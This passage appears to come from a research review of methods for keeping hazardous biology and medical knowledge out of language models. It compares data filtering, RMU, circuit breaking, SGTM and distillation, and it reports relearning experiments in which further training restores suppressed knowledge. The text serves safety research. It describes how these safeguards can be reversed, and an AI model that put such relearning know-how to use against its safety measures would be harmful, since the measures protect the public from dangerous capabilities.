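General ability fell only slightly. The largest drop was on MMLU with the strong filter, where above-chance accuracy was 9% lower. With the weak filter it was less than 1% lower. The weak-filter model also scored seven points higher on LAMBADA, which ignorance of pathogens seems unlikely to have caused. Two separately trained models can evidently differ for reasons unrelated to the filtered subject, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence that filtering had a side effect.

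These tests measure comprehension and common sense more than long reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues did not train the models to hold conversations. The models scored 45% on MMLU, so they would probably have solved few competition problems even without a filter.

### Why the test needed rewriting

The answers to the original WMDP biology questions are easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and that three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the four options, without the question. The researchers dropped the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three models answered correctly this way, leaving 868.

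The second version keeps the questions but hides the options. The program calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, corrects for length, and counts the most probable as the model's choice. This version leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

The filtered models might also have scored badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the harder questions, so practice with the format did not close the gap.

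The rewritten test also casts doubt on earlier results. On the original biology questions, the filtered models still scored 40% and 41%, partly by guessing well from the options. The three models that Li and colleagues treated with RMU scored between 31% and 34%. These were different models, but they had started with much higher scores and should have been at least as good at guessing. A model that knew nothing about the subject would probably score above 25%, so a score near 25% may not mean perfect removal. RMU may therefore have disrupted both the models' knowledge and their ability to compare options.

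O'Brien and colleagues' comparison with circuit breaking fits this explanation. Circuit breaking lowered the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score slightly more than filtering did, but lowered its score slightly less when the answer options were hidden.

### Training the knowledge back in

To test how durable the ignorance was, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. According to the paper, the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as any of the unlearned ones. Still, 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the amount used in the original training, and they acknowledge that it is not much in absolute terms. They expect an attacker to find it harder to get good training text than computing power.

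A second experiment used Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers. The model treated with circuit breaking quickly regained its hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This result shows most clearly the difference between suppressing knowledge and never learning it.

O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite the forget-set papers with false information, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, although the researchers had expected the false claims to make the models harder to retrain. They suspect that biology-themed text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, part of any recovery on a relearning test may reflect better guessing rather than recovered facts.

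### When the prompt supplies the facts

The filtered models could still use hazardous biology information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of forget-set papers. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for a non-expert who could read the abstract. The models answered the questions twice, once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well.

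So a model can lack a fact and still be able to use it when given it. This is stronger evidence than most unlearning results because no retain set protected the ability. The filtered models learned to read scientific abstracts by training on other text, with very little of it on the subject of these abstracts.

However, a question that is trivial with the abstract at hand mostly tests whether the model can find the right sentence, not whether it could plan an experiment or draw a conclusion from several facts. A harder version could spread the necessary facts over three passages so that no single passage answers the question. If the filtered models matched the unfiltered one there too, the case for separating knowledge from reasoning would be much stronger.

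Models treated with circuit breaking often failed even when the abstract contained the answer. Models that lacked the knowledge could do the task, so missing knowledge alone does not explain these failures. Researchers could use the same test on any unlearned model. If a model fails a virology question when the answer is in the text it was given, the method has damaged its ability to read about viruses, and the failure does not show that it has forgotten virology. Further training on biology, combined with the abstract, defeated every defence in the study, so the damage was not permanent.

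Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies. They suggest that a filter can keep out a scientific fact because it is precise and comes from few documents, while a model can be abusive without any precise knowledge. This is a hypothesis, but it would fit the difficulty Atil and colleagues had reducing toxicity with a method designed for knowledge.

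### Wikipedia without its biology articles

Small losses in neighbouring subjects may not show up in O'Brien and colleagues' overall scores. Shilov and colleagues looked for such losses in much smaller models they trained on Wikipedia. One filter removed only the biology articles, while a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. They compared both filters with SGTM, which confines biology to a reserved part of the network and then deletes that part.

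They measured prediction error and converted it into compute, because the same rise in error can mean a lot or a little depending on where it starts. To do this, they trained four ordinary models of 34 to 254 million parameters and fitted a curve for each group of subjects:

$$\ell = \alpha\, C^{-\beta}$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error and $C$ the training compute. If the ordinary model has error $\ell_0$ and another model has error $\ell$, the compute penalty is

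$$1 - \left(\frac{\ell_0}{\ell}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A penalty of 7% means ordinary training would have reached the same error with 7% less compute. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Articles tested | Biology filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95–96% | 95–96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

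The 7% penalty is good evidence that biology shares something with neighbouring subjects, because filtering doesn't scramble activations or reverse training. Biology made up 3.7% of the text and the number of training steps stayed the same, so the filtered model read about 4% more of everything else, including medicine. It still predicted articles on medicine and related subjects less well than the ordinary model did. Shilov and colleagues expect that a perfect filter would have a larger effect, because this one left the biology inside medical articles.

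SGTM's penalty on the same subjects was more than five times as large. The part of the model that SGTM reserves probably learned from many medical articles that had no confident label, and deleting it removed that knowledge too. The method therefore likely accounts for much of the 38%.

The filtered models got better at culture, geography and history, which Shilov and colleagues attribute to the extra training on those subjects. With the biology filter, the gain was equivalent to 10% more compute, which seems high for 4% more training text. A model with less to learn may have had more capacity for the rest, much as Peng, Fang and Sun proposed for reasoning. But a 10% change in compute corresponds to only a small change in error, so the difference could also be due to chance. Better prediction of history articles is also not evidence of better reasoning.

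### How long the models took to learn biology

Shilov and colleagues then trained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model did. Each step included about 260,000 tokens of biology. The first learning time in Ebbinghaus's formula for savings can be measured on a model that had learned little biology. The last column uses the time for the model trained with the strict filter.

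| Model | Steps | Biology tokens | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 86% |
| Biology filter | 325 | 85 million | 7% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 0% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 0% |

RMU therefore left most of the model's knowledge of biology in place. The biology filter's small saving may come from what the model trained with that filter had learned from articles on medicine and chemistry.

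The SGTM model might have taken as long to recover as the strictly filtered model only because SGTM had made it slightly worse overall. To test this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models from earlier in their training, when their general knowledge was no better than the SGTM model's. In this comparison, the SGTM model took about as long to recover as the model with the biology filter. The SGTM model's biology error fell faster at first, which they interpret as a sign that SGTM had erased some of the knowledge only superficially.

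SGTM's final deletion resembles a brain lesion, but the standard version had learned very little biology before the deletion. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85%, because the small reserved part could not learn the subject properly by itself. A looser version had a larger reserved part and also let biology articles change some of the shared weights. Its penalty rose from 30% before the deletion to 88% after it. This is a much better lesion experiment, because a model with a fair knowledge of biology lost most of it when the researchers switched off a known set of weights.

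In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in Spanish and English. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it. Across models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models. Separation might therefore get easier with scale, but this may not hold for biology and medicine, which share far more vocabulary than the two languages do.

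Shilov and colleagues describe these experiments as a proof of concept. Their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so their conclusions depend entirely on prediction error. Biology was also a larger share of the training text than a hazardous subject would normally be.

### Copying a suppressed model into fresh weights

A developer who has already trained a model on everything can still produce a model close to one that never learned the subject. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities.

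They studied two pairs of abilities. In one, a 100-million-parameter model learned English and Korean, and Korean was the target. In the other, a model learned all four arithmetic operations, and the targets were multiplication and division. For each pair, they also trained a control model on data that excluded the target.

Lee and colleagues first trained two student models to copy the control. One student started as the fully trained model, and the other started with random weights. Both ended up producing almost exactly the same outputs as the control, even on the target. But when they trained both students on the target for up to 500 steps, the one that had started fully trained relearned it much faster than the other, which took about as long as the control.

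Two models can therefore give the same answers to everything and still differ in the knowledge stored in their weights. Even an unlearning method that made a model's outputs exactly match those of a control never trained on the material might leave the knowledge in place. This is a serious problem for any conclusion that relies only on test scores taken just after unlearning.

In practice a developer has no such control to copy, so Lee and colleagues unlearned the target with an ordinary method and used the suppressed model as the teacher for a student with random weights. The student learned the abilities the teacher still expressed, but mostly not those it held without expressing. In some cases the student relearned the target almost as slowly as the control did. The best arithmetic teacher scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. The RMU teacher scored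 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

The arithmetic experiment shows that a network can learn to add and subtract without learning to multiply or divide. This is a finer separation than Merullo and colleagues found when they damaged arithmetic as a whole. But it is only a single dissociation, because Lee and colleagues did not try to teach multiplication without addition. That might be impossible for large numbers, since long multiplication requires adding the partial results.

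Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a student that was only partly random. If $\theta_s$ is the suppressed model and $N$ is random noise, the student starts from

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_s + \alpha\beta N$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the suppressed model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, it is a new random network. The student then copies the suppressed model until it performs nearly as well on the retained ability.

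Resistance to relearning increased gradually with $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 was enough to help for Korean, but multiplication and division needed at least 0.55. At least by this measure, there seems to be no sharp boundary between suppressed and absent knowledge. At its strongest, the method matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute.

Results were less clear for hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The method slowed relearning, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues think the student had too little training to recover fully, because they could use only a tiny fraction of the amount of text used to train the original model.

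### Models that grew up without medicine

Two follow-ups in 2026 kept medicine out of training and used biology as the neighbouring subject. Both varied model size, though neither used models as large as those of O'Brien and colleagues. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared a filter that removes whole documents with one that hides only the medical words and phrases.

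Both filters had more effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document filter left the model as poor at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with about 30 times less compute. The finer filter left it as poor as one trained with over 7,000 times less. With either filter, the largest model scored close to chance on two medical exams. The finer filter slightly lowered that model's biology score and had no visible effect on its scores in other sciences or the humanities.

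A model that has never learned medicine can write nonsense about it. One of the largest model's answers began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and went on to repeat the last word. Many of the failures that Ko and colleagues found after RMU looked like breakdowns in writing rather than simple ignorance, but incoherent answers on one subject are therefore weaker evidence of damage from unlearning than they appear. A larger model might stay fluent, however, and the finer filter also deprived this model of practice in using medical words in sentences.

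Rathi and Radford also trained a simple classifier on the models' activations to tell medical words from others. It worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller in larger models. But the filtered models were worse at separating text about neurology from text about infectious disease. They had a broad category for medicine without its subdivisions, perhaps because all medical words were equally unfamiliar.

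Warrington and Shallice treated this kind of broad recognition as evidence of surviving knowledge. In a language model, at least, recognising the category does not show that the model has hidden detailed knowledge.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that filtering was much easier to reverse than the earlier results suggest. Their largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, was trained without the most medical fifth of the original training text. After further training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models had needed at least 85 million tokens.

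The way recovery was measured may explain some of this difference. Glarou and Jaggi's models had learned from web pages, so they would have learned both medicine and the style of research papers from the first papers they read, and learning either one lowers prediction error. Shilov and colleagues tested their models on Wikipedia articles, whose style the models had already learned. In either case, the number of tokens needed for recovery is a poor measure of missing knowledge unless the test separates subject from style.

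Glarou and Jaggi also measured how improbable the correct answers to exam questions were under each model. At every model size, filtering out medicine made the correct biology answers less probable, and the effect was between a quarter and just over a third as large as for medical answers. This agrees with Shilov and colleagues' finding that performance on neighbouring subjects drops even without unlearning. Some of the drop in biology probably occurred because the filter removed biology documents by mistake.

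### Missing from the start, or lost later

Neurologists distinguish acquired damage, which affects an ability someone already had, from developmental conditions, in which the ability never formed normally. The effects can be very different. Many adults lose much of their speech after damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere, while children with similar damage in infancy usually learn to talk, because other parts of the brain take over. The children are evidence that speech can develop without those areas, but not that an ordinary adult can do without them.

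A model trained without a subject can sometimes learn the same ideas from other sources. Suppose an ordinary model learns from virology how something can enter a host and make it produce copies, then uses that idea to explain computer worms. A filtered model, trained without virology, could learn the idea from articles on computer security and explain worms equally well. But removing virology from the ordinary model after training might damage its explanation, because it had come to rely on what it learned about viruses. The filtered model's success would show only that a model can learn about worms without virology.

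The same caution applies to losses in ability. If a model trained without biology articles predicts medical articles less well than the ordinary model does, biology articles must have helped the ordinary model learn medicine. They might have supplied facts that medical articles assume, or just given the model more practice with the same vocabulary. Neither would show whether the ordinary model stores the two subjects together.

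Glarou and Jaggi have some evidence that timing matters in language models too. Besides filtering, they repeatedly interrupted training with a step of gradient ascent on medical text. Some models received these steps from the beginning, and others received the same number of steps but only after 60% of their training. Starting late harmed biology more at all three model sizes they compared. In the 521-million-parameter model, the loss on biology answers rose by 1.02 with the late start and by 0.70 with the early one.

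One explanation is that a model suppressed from the start learns biology in a way that relies less on medicine, while a model suppressed later has already learned biology that depends on it. But the late steps were also closer together, and Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model for each condition. To explain how timing interacts with size, they instead suggest that small models need more training before medicine and biology become distinct enough to suppress one without suppressing the other.

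Filtered models are still useful for studying acquired damage, because they show how much neighbouring knowledge a model lacks when it was never trained on the target subject. If unlearning does more harm than that, the extra harm must come from the method or from connections formed while the model learned both subjects. There is no such comparison for the collapse in Zephyr-7B's virology performance. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their measure of harmless biology because it overlaps with WMDP. But they have released their models, so researchers could test the filtered ones on the same MMLU virology questions, apply RMU to the unfiltered model, and compare the scores.
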